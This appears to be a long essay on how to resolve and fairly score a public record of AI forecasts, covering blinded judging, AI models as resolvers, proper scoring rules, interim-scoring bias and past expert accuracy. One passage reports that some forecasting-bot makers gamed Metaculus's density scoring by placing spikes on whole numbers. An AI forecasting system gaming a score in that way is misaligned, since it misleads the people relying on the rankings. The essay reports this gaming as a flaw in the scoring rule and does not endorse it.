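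The evidence that blinding matters is mixed. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites several reviews of trials in which blinded and unblinded judges assessed the same outcomes. The unblinded judges overstated the treatment's benefit by 27% to 36%. The MetaBLIND study found no clear effect, but it compared different trials, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* cites a review of 47 trials in which committees and local investigators reached the same results on average. It suggests that committees may matter most where the investigators know who received which treatment and mistakes are likely.

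The type of outcome explains some of the disagreement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded judging had a negligible effect when researchers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but clearly exaggerated treatment effects for subjective ones. A prediction record should therefore focus on blinding the judges of entries with subjective terms such as "substantially assist", and doesn't need to blind those who check a company's published revenue.

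The keepers can hide the forecaster's name from the judges. They can also hide the probability, because a judge who sees "90%" knows that a yes will help the forecaster. A judge may still recognize a famous prediction, so the keepers can ask the judges to guess the author after each ruling. If the guesses are usually right, the blinding has failed. A judge may also favor one side of the debate over how fast AI will advance, and editing the entry cannot remove that bias. Most entries ask whether AI will do something by a certain date, so a yes usually supports people who expected fast progress, whoever wrote the entry. The keepers can offset this by pairing judges who disagree about the pace of progress and publishing each judge's expectations.

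Judges should also see entries that nobody has claimed as a success. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* found that some committees review only the events that local investigators report, while others review every patient. The first kind of committee can reject false reports but can't find a stroke that the hospital missed. Similarly, if forecasters submit only their apparent successes, the panel can't discover an event that was given a low probability but happened unnoticed.

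### AI models as judges

Checking outcomes by hand is slow, so several researchers have tested whether AI models can do the checking. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolved them the following January. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled separately. The 131 questions they disagreed on went to a fourth agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

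An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have voided. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. This is impressive, but they had kept only questions that an AI agent rated as certain to be resolvable automatically. The error rate for predictions taken from podcasts would probably be higher.

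The agents were especially unlikely to void a question. The expert thought that three of the 100 should be voided, but the system voided only five of the 1,499, and the Gemini agents on their own would have voided none. The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. When a question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, they got it wrong, because a lack of news reports did not mean that no names had been added. Many AI entries pose the same problem, since an obscure model can pass a threshold without press coverage.

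*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three cheaper models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving each model the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models read one another's arguments before voting, accuracy fell to 76.1%, apparently because models that had been right switched to the answers of confidently wrong ones. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% for sports to 58% for questions about companies, which are closer to what an AI record would contain.

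Kota's most useful result is that the models were right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where they agreed and were most confident. A record could let AI models settle such entries and send the rest to people.

People will disagree most over the harder entries. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best three matched the final ruling 88% to 90% of the time. But Polymarket's voters made those rulings, and they can be wrong. Wen and colleagues also told the models to use only information from before the ruling, which is a weaker safeguard than blocking later pages. Even well-written entries will need judges. In a separate test, models that read only a question's rules could barely predict whether it would end in dispute (57% accuracy at best, where guessing gives 50%), and Wen and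 colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports.

In an August 2026 review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help score ten predictions the forecaster had made about what AI would do that year. One prediction gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party. Fable judged that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably had not happened yet. The forecaster leaned towards Sol but called the result unclear. Fable also ruled at first that AI could make a coherent four-minute film, but when the forecaster asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

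The forecaster had also given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI had since settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write such a paper. The forecaster judged the prediction "beaten in spirit".

These models were useful for finding evidence, and the forecaster was right not to accept every verdict. But Fable also helped score a prediction about playing Pokémon, and part of the evidence was that Fable itself had finished a Pokémon game. A record should not use a model to judge an entry about itself or its maker's other products.

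### When evidence is late, missing or disputed

AI companies often have capabilities that they have not announced. One of Levermore's milestones was for AI to write an essay that would earn high marks at a high school. He ruled that AI had not reached it as of February 2023. A reader then pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which Levermore agreed would pass. He kept his ruling because the chatbot had come out too late, though he accepted that OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model earlier. Counting the milestone as met would have raised the researchers' Brier score to 0.24.

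A well-written deadline makes clear whether the event must happen by then or become public by then. If an entry leaves this open, the record's keepers should judge the prediction by what was public at the deadline and add later disclosures as dated notes. They should accept a company's claim about what it had in private only if an outsider has checked dated evidence for it.

Sometimes nobody runs the test, or nobody publishes the result. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at the game *Angry Birds* within six years. It had not, perhaps because no leading lab was still interested. In AI Digest's question about RE-Bench, the official result came from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had published their results. In such a question, "best score" means "best published score", and the entry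 should say so. AI Digest's 2026 survey does this for a test that OpenAI maintains. According to Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, the question resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a result that year.

Sources can also disagree. For FrontierMath, AI Digest took its starting score of 24% from OpenAI's own testing and its final score of 40.7% from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had measured the starting model, o3, at 18.7%, so using its scores for both would have shown a gain of 22 points rather than about 17. For OSWorld, bettors argued over whether results on a revised version of the test should count. One Claude model scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI system fell from 36% to about 31%, so no simple adjustment could convert scores between the two versions.

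A source may be wrong for a few hours. Polymarket had a question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which it would settle using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Shortly before the deadline, the map changed to show the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the question to yes. The change then disappeared, and the institute said it had not approved it. If the keepers of the record wait a few weeks before finalizing a ruling, they will catch most such errors.

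### A procedure for resolving entries

The robotaxi entry named three adjudicators who would decide by majority vote. The procedure below gives the same result but needs the third adjudicator only when the first two disagree.

1. **Prepare the file.** A staff member collects the evidence, with help from an AI model, and saves a copy of every source. The file contains the claim and the resolution criteria but leaves out the author's name and probability.
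2. **Rule separately.** Two judges each choose yes, no or void, and write down why. They can't see each other's ruling or any ruling by an AI model. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a similar safeguard when people rated AI-written forecasting arguments for 170 events, hiding both which model had written each one and how an AI judge had scored it.
3. **Give two readings.** Each judge rules once on the exact wording (strict) and once on what a sensible reader would have taken the claim to mean (generous).
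4. **Settle disagreements.** The third adjudicator rules without seeing the other two rulings. If all three differ, the entry is void.
5. **Invite appeals.** The keepers publish the ruling and the file, and anyone has 30 days to submit evidence. Someone who took no part in the ruling decides the appeal.
6. **Close the entry.** After that, the keepers correct only their own factual mistakes, and leave the old result visible.

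Appeals bring in evidence that the keepers missed. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. A reader might well have known about the higher score. Appeals should add only modest work, since Kota reports that people challenge only about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed through the system Polymarket uses.

The keepers should publish how often the two judges agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. About 70% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved to no. Two judges who each answered no at random 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). If real judges agree on 90% of entries, their Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76, which means their agreement is about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

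The strict result is the official one because the forecaster accepted the strict criteria. Publishing the generous result next to it shows how much the outcome depends on wording. "Generous" means generous to the claim, which can hurt the forecaster, as the table shows.

| Predictions | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 48% correct | 67% correct, counting partial hits in full |
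| State of AI Report, 2025 only | 20% correct | 70% correct, counting partial hits in full |
| 2016 survey, if explaining moves is the only disputed milestone | Brier score 0.19 | Brier score 0.21 |
| Planned Obsolescence, mathematics paper | No, Brier score 0.04 | Yes, Brier score 0.64 |

When a forecaster's two scores are far apart, the keepers should list the entries that caused the gap. There may be only one or two, and readers can then look at the evidence and decide for themselves.

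## Scoring the forecasts fairly

Once the judges have ruled, the keepers can compare each ruling with the probability the forecaster gave. To do this they need a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe is right.

Some obvious formulas fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six. She would average 0.72 points by saying 17%, 0.80 by saying 5%, and even more by saying 0%. Forecasters would score best under this rule by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%, so the record would overstate their certainty.

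### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Written as a formula, the Brier score for one entry is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, but she can reduce (p − q)² to zero by reporting the probability she believes, p = q. If the robotaxi columnist believes the probability is 60%, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%.

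The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p for a yes and ln(1 − p) for a no. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the best report is again p = q.

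The two scores treat surprises differently. Suppose one group gives an event a 2.3% chance, another gives it 8.6%, and it happens. (Both figures come from the 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

| | Group that said 2.3% | Group that said 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happens | 0.95 | 0.84 |
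| Logarithmic score, event happens | −3.77 | −2.45 |
| Brier score, event doesn't happen | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score, event doesn't happen | −0.02 | −0.09 |

Both groups look very poor on the Brier score, where the worst possible score is 1. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.32, which corresponds to a *likelihood ratio* of e^1.32, or about 3.7. This means the second group gave the outcome about 3.7 times the probability that the first group did (8.6% against 2.3%). A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on this question should now favour the second by 3.7 to 1. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have favoured the first group by only 1.07 to 1.

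With enough data, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will score best under any proper rule. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. For example, if one of 20 events happens, a forecaster who gave each event 1% has a better Brier score than one who gave each 12% (0.049 against 0.052), but a worse logarithmic score (−0.240 against −0.227). If the record's keepers chose the rule after seeing the results, they could decide which forecaster ranked higher.

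Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. But a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. An AI record could use the Brier score as its official score, since it is bounded and easier to explain, and print the logarithmic score beside it.

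### Scoring quantities and dates

A forecast of a revenue figure or an arrival date spreads its probability over many possible values. The usual score for such a forecast is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which treats it as a long series of yes-or-no questions: will it happen by January 2027, by February 2027, and so on. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all of them, each multiplied by the length of time it covers. With ever shorter steps, this becomes

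CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome at or below x, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Forecasters get their best expected score on each question in the series by reporting the probabilities they believe, so this also gives them their best expected total.

The CRPS for a date is measured in years, and lower is better. If an event happens in January 2029, a forecaster who was certain it would happen in January 2031 scores 2 years. Another forecaster, who spread her probability evenly from January 2027 to January 2035, has the same midpoint but scores 1.17 years because she expressed her uncertainty. If the event had happened in January 2031, the certain forecaster would have scored a perfect 0 and she would have scored 0.67.

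Scores in years can't be added to scores in dollars, so each entry should specify a fixed amount, in the same units as its score, by which the keepers will divide that score. For fast-growing quantities, such as AI companies' revenue, the keepers should apply the CRPS to the logarithm of the figure, so that guessing half the true value gets the same penalty as guessing double.

Metaculus instead scores forecasts of quantities by the probability density placed exactly on the outcome. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that some bot makers exploited this on questions with whole-number answers by putting tall spikes of density on the whole numbers and none between them. Metaculus had to convert the questions to another format. The trick gains almost nothing under the CRPS, which depends on how far the probability lies from the outcome.

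Many surveys ask only for the dates by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. When Levermore scored the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, he had to guess the chances for the years in between. The keepers can avoid guessing by scoring the three dates directly. For each date, let a be the stated chance that the event happens by then. If the event happens after that date, the penalty is a times the number of years between them. If it happens before, the penalty is (1 − a) times that number. The table shows the penalties for an event that happens in 2030.

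| Stated chance | Forecaster's date | When the event came | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2 years later | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| 50% | 2032 | 2 years earlier | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 90% | 2045 | 15 years earlier | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |

The average penalty is 0.9. This rule is also proper. If the forecaster moves her 10% date slightly later, she loses 0.9 per year of movement in the one case in ten where the event has already happened, and gains 0.1 per year in the other nine. The expected loss and gain are both 0.09, so she can't improve on her honest date.

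A forecaster who picks her own 10% dates could get a good Brier score by naming dates so early that the events are almost impossible. If each forecast is scored as "10%" according to whether the event has happened by its date, she would score close to 0.01 every time.

### Why an interim record makes good forecasters look too cautious

Most AI entries are about whether something will happen by a certain date. Such an entry can resolve to yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve to no only when the date arrives. Anyone who scores the record before then will count only the events that have already happened and leave out all the entries that will resolve to no.

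Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within five years. Her probabilities are exactly right, and the risk is the same every year (about 9.7%). After two years, about 18 of the events have happened, and those questions have resolved to yes. None has resolved to no, because the five years aren't over. Among the resolved questions, the events she called 40% likely happened every time, so a rival who gave every event 90% would look more accurate.

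| Brier score on resolved questions | Said 40% | Said 90% |
|---|---|---|
| After two years (about 18 yes, 0 no) | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| After five years (40 yes, 60 no) | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Early scoring made people who expected fast progress look bad on the AI Forecast Ledger, where the deadlines differed, but it makes them look good when the deadlines are the same. A young record could easily have both problems, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

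Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one happening by its deadline. He then checked the forecaster's calibration at ten moments. At the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

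Lehmann found the same effect in real data. In August 2024 he collected all 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, with 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had a scheduled date still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for a given forecast. The shift had to be upward, because an event that resolves early in this way must have happened. It is modest because few of the questions had distant deadlines. In a new AI record with many questions about 2030, far more of the early results would come from events that happened before their deadlines.

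Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found the problem in 41 questions that asked when some AI development would happen. Taken together, the 41 questions suggest, if anything, that forecasters expected progress too soon. The seven that had resolved give the opposite impression, because six of them resolved earlier than forecasters expected. Across the full set, forecasters had given 11 developments at least a 25% chance of having happened by the time Dillon checked. If they were right, about six or more of the 11 should have happened, but only four had. The sample is tiny, and one of the remaining seven arguably should have counted as a yes.

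The simplest remedy is to leave each entry out of every score until its scheduled date, even if the event happens sooner. The keepers can still announce the event as soon as the judges rule that it has happened. This works, but a record that opens in 2027 would have no scores for its five-year questions until 2032.

Lehmann prefers collecting probabilities for each year. In the toy case, the forecaster would say 10% by the end of the first year, 18% by the second, 26% by the third, 34% by the fourth and 40% by the fifth. After two years, the keepers could score all 100 questions against her 18%. They would count 18 yes and 82 no, and find her perfectly calibrated. If an author has given only a five-year figure, the keepers could assume a constant yearly risk, but someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would put most of the risk in the later years. The keepers should therefore ask for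 the yearly figures when they register the entry.

Asking about a fixed period also avoids the problem. The robotaxi entry covers trips in the last quarter of 2030, so it can't resolve to yes in 2028.

### Forecasters who want credit sooner

Early resolution can also change what forecasters say. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider someone who receives her score as soon as the event happens and who, like most people, would rather have a reward now than later. Being right about an early event is then worth more to her than being right at the deadline, so she has a reason to report a higher probability than she believes. Under the Brier score, her best report is

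G = (q + er) ÷ (1 + er),

where q is her true belief, e is the part of q that she gives to the event happening early, and r is how much extra she values an early payoff. If she believes 40%, with half of that early, and values an early payoff 50% more, she should report 45%. Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for the CRPS, under which impatient forecasters move their dates earlier.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this on Metaculus, where users earn reputation points rather than money on most questions. They compared 775 events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could happen early, and studied the 202 forecasters who had made enough predictions of both kinds. When these forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. After weighting the two groups to cover similar topics, they estimated that forecasters gave events that happened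 70% of the time an average probability of 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could happen early.

Impatience may not be the only cause, since people may also overestimate how soon dramatic things happen. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the forecasts were too low on a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen, which they consider hard to explain as a cognitive bias. This result is good evidence against a general tendency to say yes. But it doesn't rule out overestimating change, because people who do that would also give too low a chance to things staying the same.

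Forecasters give too high a probability to events that can happen early. Scoring the record too soon makes those forecasts look too low, which can hide the error or even encourage it.

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies. Organizers could pay more for later results, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. They could correct the forecasts afterwards, but they would need to know how much people exaggerate. They could drop rewards altogether, but forecasters would still care about their reputations. Hoga and Lehmann favour evaluating forecasts only on a date fixed in advance. The keepers would already be doing this if they waited for the scheduled date. Fixing the date won't help much with statements taken from podcasts, because a guest whose prediction comes true early will get public credit whatever the keepers do.

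### Comparing people who answered different questions

A forecaster who predicts next month's model releases will usually have a better Brier score than one who predicts the next decade's unemployment, even if she has less insight. The fairest comparison uses only the questions both people answered. Metaculus does this with a head-to-head score, which is 100 × ln(a ÷ b), where a and b are the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. A score of 10 means the first forecaster gave that outcome about 11% more probability than the second, for example 55% rather than 50%.

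To compare many people at once, Metaculus gives each person a Peer score, which is the average of their head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question. If an event happens after three people gave it 80%, 50% and 20%, their Peer scores are +93, +22 and −115, which add up to zero. Peer scores adjust for hard questions, because everyone does badly on those. They also depend on the competition, so a good score against careless forecasters shows less skill than the same score against professionals.

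If an AI record ranks forecasters by their average score, they can gain by skipping difficult questions. Metaculus gives zero for a skipped question and ranks by the total. In its spring 2026 contest for AI systems, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. For questions that everyone receives, the record's keepers can fill each gap with a standard forecast, so that skipping brings no gain. They can also publish how many of these questions each person answered.

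Forecasts made on different dates are hard to compare fairly, because someone who forecasts in November knows more than someone who forecast in January. The blogger niplav found, in data from Metaculus and another site, that forecasts made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than later ones. Metaculus accounts for this by scoring each person's standing forecast at every moment and averaging over the whole life of the question. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Without this rule, users could improve their scores by starting near 100% on a question that can resolve early only as yes, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, and lowering their forecasts later. A small team could use a simpler method and compare people's standing forecasts on 30 June and 31 December each year.

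**Correlated questions.** If AI progress speeds up, dozens of entries may resolve to yes together, and whoever expected fast progress will seem to have been right dozens of times. When every pair of n entries has a correlation of c, they carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 entries carry less information than five independent ones. Dillon's analysis of 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments had this problem. Forecasters had expected about 17 to resolve to yes, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of a count that low, but Dillon warned that they probably weren't and called the evidence weak.

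Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are likely to resolve together. The keepers can do the same by grouping entries about the same development, such as the three versions of the Millennium Prize question, and giving each group a total weight of one. They should choose the groups before anything resolves. Grouping won't remove the effect of an unusually fast or slow year for the whole field, so results from a single year are not very reliable.

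### How many entries a comparison needs

Metaculus' contests between professional forecasters and AI bots show roughly how much luck to expect. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 head-to-head points over 99 questions. The 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. This implies that the gap on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. In the second quarter of 2025, when the teams disagreed more, the standard deviation was about 42 points.

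One can use these figures to calculate how many independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| Average gap | Questions needed, spring 2026 spread | Questions needed, 2025 spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | 140 |
| 5 points | 100 | 550 |
| 1.25 points | 1,650 | 8,800 |

These comparisons are between teams, whose combined forecasts tend to be steadier than one person's. The best individual professional in the spring contest had an average Peer score of 25.3, with an interval from 18.9 to 31.7. Eight of the other nine professionals had averages within that interval, so even 99 questions were too few to clearly separate most of the professionals.

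Under the rule proposed for the 2027 record, everyone would get 20 common questions a year. After five years, two people who answered all of them would have 100 questions in common, and not all of those would have resolved. Asking more people doesn't fix this shortage of outcomes, because 170 people who answer the same ten questions still produce only ten. For the first few years, the keepers should publish each person's average with its interval and not rank people.

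### What a forecaster has to beat

A Brier score also needs a *baseline forecast* for comparison, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. The usual choice is 50% on every question, which scores 0.25, but this is often too easy to beat. Metaculus users beat it with a score of 0.203 on the 41 AI questions that Dillon examined. But only 11 of the developments happened, so a forecast of 30% on every question would have scored better, at 0.197. Someone could have chosen 30% without hindsight, because it is roughly the share of all Metaculus questions that resolve to yes.

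When forecasting a quantity, a baseline can be "no change" or "the trend continues". For an event with a prediction market, it can be the market price, which is hard to beat. *ForecastBench*, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, shows forecasters the current price on some of its questions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than if they had repeated that price.

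The keepers should report the difference between a forecaster's score and the baseline's, not the percentage improvement. *Forecasting* (2020) lists percentage improvement among the commonly used scores that are not proper. Suppose the baseline for an event is 10% and a forecaster believes 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's penalty is only 0.01, so even a small penalty for her is a large percentage loss. If the keepers average these percentages across entries, she maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.5% instead of the 30% she believes.

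Most claims taken from interviews have no market price and no obvious trend, but AI forecasting systems can give a probability for any entry on the day it enters the record. They are now good enough to be a demanding baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a baseline should combine a few of the best systems instead of averaging everything available.

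The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the top systems may partly be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is fair, and it matters for an AI record because many entries will have no market price to copy. The questions in the Metaculus contests also resolved within months, so near-parity on them does not show that bots can forecast AI five years ahead as well as professionals can.

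The keepers must save the AI forecast when they register the entry, along with the model's version and instructions. They can't ask a 2030 model what it would have said in 2027, because it may have learned the answer in training. The AI baseline will also get harder to beat as the systems improve, so a forecaster could seem to decline without getting any worse. *The copier line* reports a similar effect on ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' published index fell 4.7 points in four months because the reference point had moved, while their underlying score stayed the same. Printing a fixed baseline next to the AI one, such as a forecast of 30% on every yes-or-no entry, would let readers compare scores from different years.

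Suppose the bots gave the robotaxi entry 45% on the day the columnist said 60%, and driverless cars then reached only 14% of trips. Her Brier score would be 0.36 against 0.20 for the bots, and her head-to-head score would be −32. One such result means very little. Based on the 2025 spread, if she kept losing by that much on average, about 14 independent entries would probably be enough to show it, which would take her seven years at two scoreable predictions a year.

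## What past records show about expert accuracy

Nobody can learn much about the robotaxi columnist's accuracy before the 2030s. But several groups recorded AI forecasts years ago, and enough of these have come due to compare the accuracy of experts, superforecasters, crowds and simple trend lines. Resolved forecasts are still scarce, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists this among the field's main weaknesses.

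### Early timelines and a mathematics test

An early attempt to compare expert and non-expert predictions was flawed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common prediction among both experts and non-experts was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed.

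Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding about non-experts to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes one reason for dismissing experts without showing that they should be trusted. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* rates AI predictions as less reliable than many other kinds, though possibly still fairly informative. It also says published dates may tend to be too early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

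*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey that Levermore later scored, gives arguments for and against trusting expert predictions about AI. A long study of political forecasting found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI progress may seem even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. Experts who noticed similar regularities in AI could use them to forecast AI progress.

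In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting company. One question concerned MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. They had expected AI to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places the first year's results in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, meaning they had thought such high scores very unlikely. Steinhardt adds that he and other experts he talked to had also expected less, but this is only an anecdote, and comparing experts with professional forecasters requires predictions from both groups recorded in advance.

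### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022, with 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams to compare their reasoning. They could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's forecasts.

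All the published accounts give a total of 169 participants, but they differ on the size of each group. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the numbers. Williams is almost certainly right, because 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

The experts were an unusual group. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of them through organizations that work on existential risk. Readers commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the full study as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. There were also few experts on any one subject. Williams counts 14 on biological risks, seven of whom completed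 the closing survey.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to four AI outcomes, as listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
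| The score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups should have been surprised that all four outcomes happened. Four events can never be more likely to happen together than the least likely one is to happen alone, so the chance was at most 8.6% by the experts' figures and 2.3% by the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', but the outcomes were not independent, since better language models would raise all the scores together.

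The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but this counts the same general surprise about language models four times. Giving the four questions a total weight of one, as the keepers would do with related entries, reduces the ratio to about 2.8 to 1. That is a reason, though far from a decisive one, to have listened somewhat more to the experts about AI in 2022.

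Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts also predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, but there it made them more accurate. Specialists may expect their own field to advance quickly whether or not it is about to.

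Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants also failed to beat the rules "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", which require no knowledge of the subject. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. The result is therefore poor evidence that a trend line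 would have predicted the jump on MATH.

Some forecasts had missed well before 2025. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the price of computing power was soon outside the tournament's 90% range, and the forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already wrong. People use such forecasts to estimate when AI will transform the economy, and a modest error in the price of computing power, compounded over decades, can move the estimated date a long way. In a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the superforecasters' median inputs gave a date of about 2090, while Cotra's own inputs had given 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

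### Two sets of predictions for 2025

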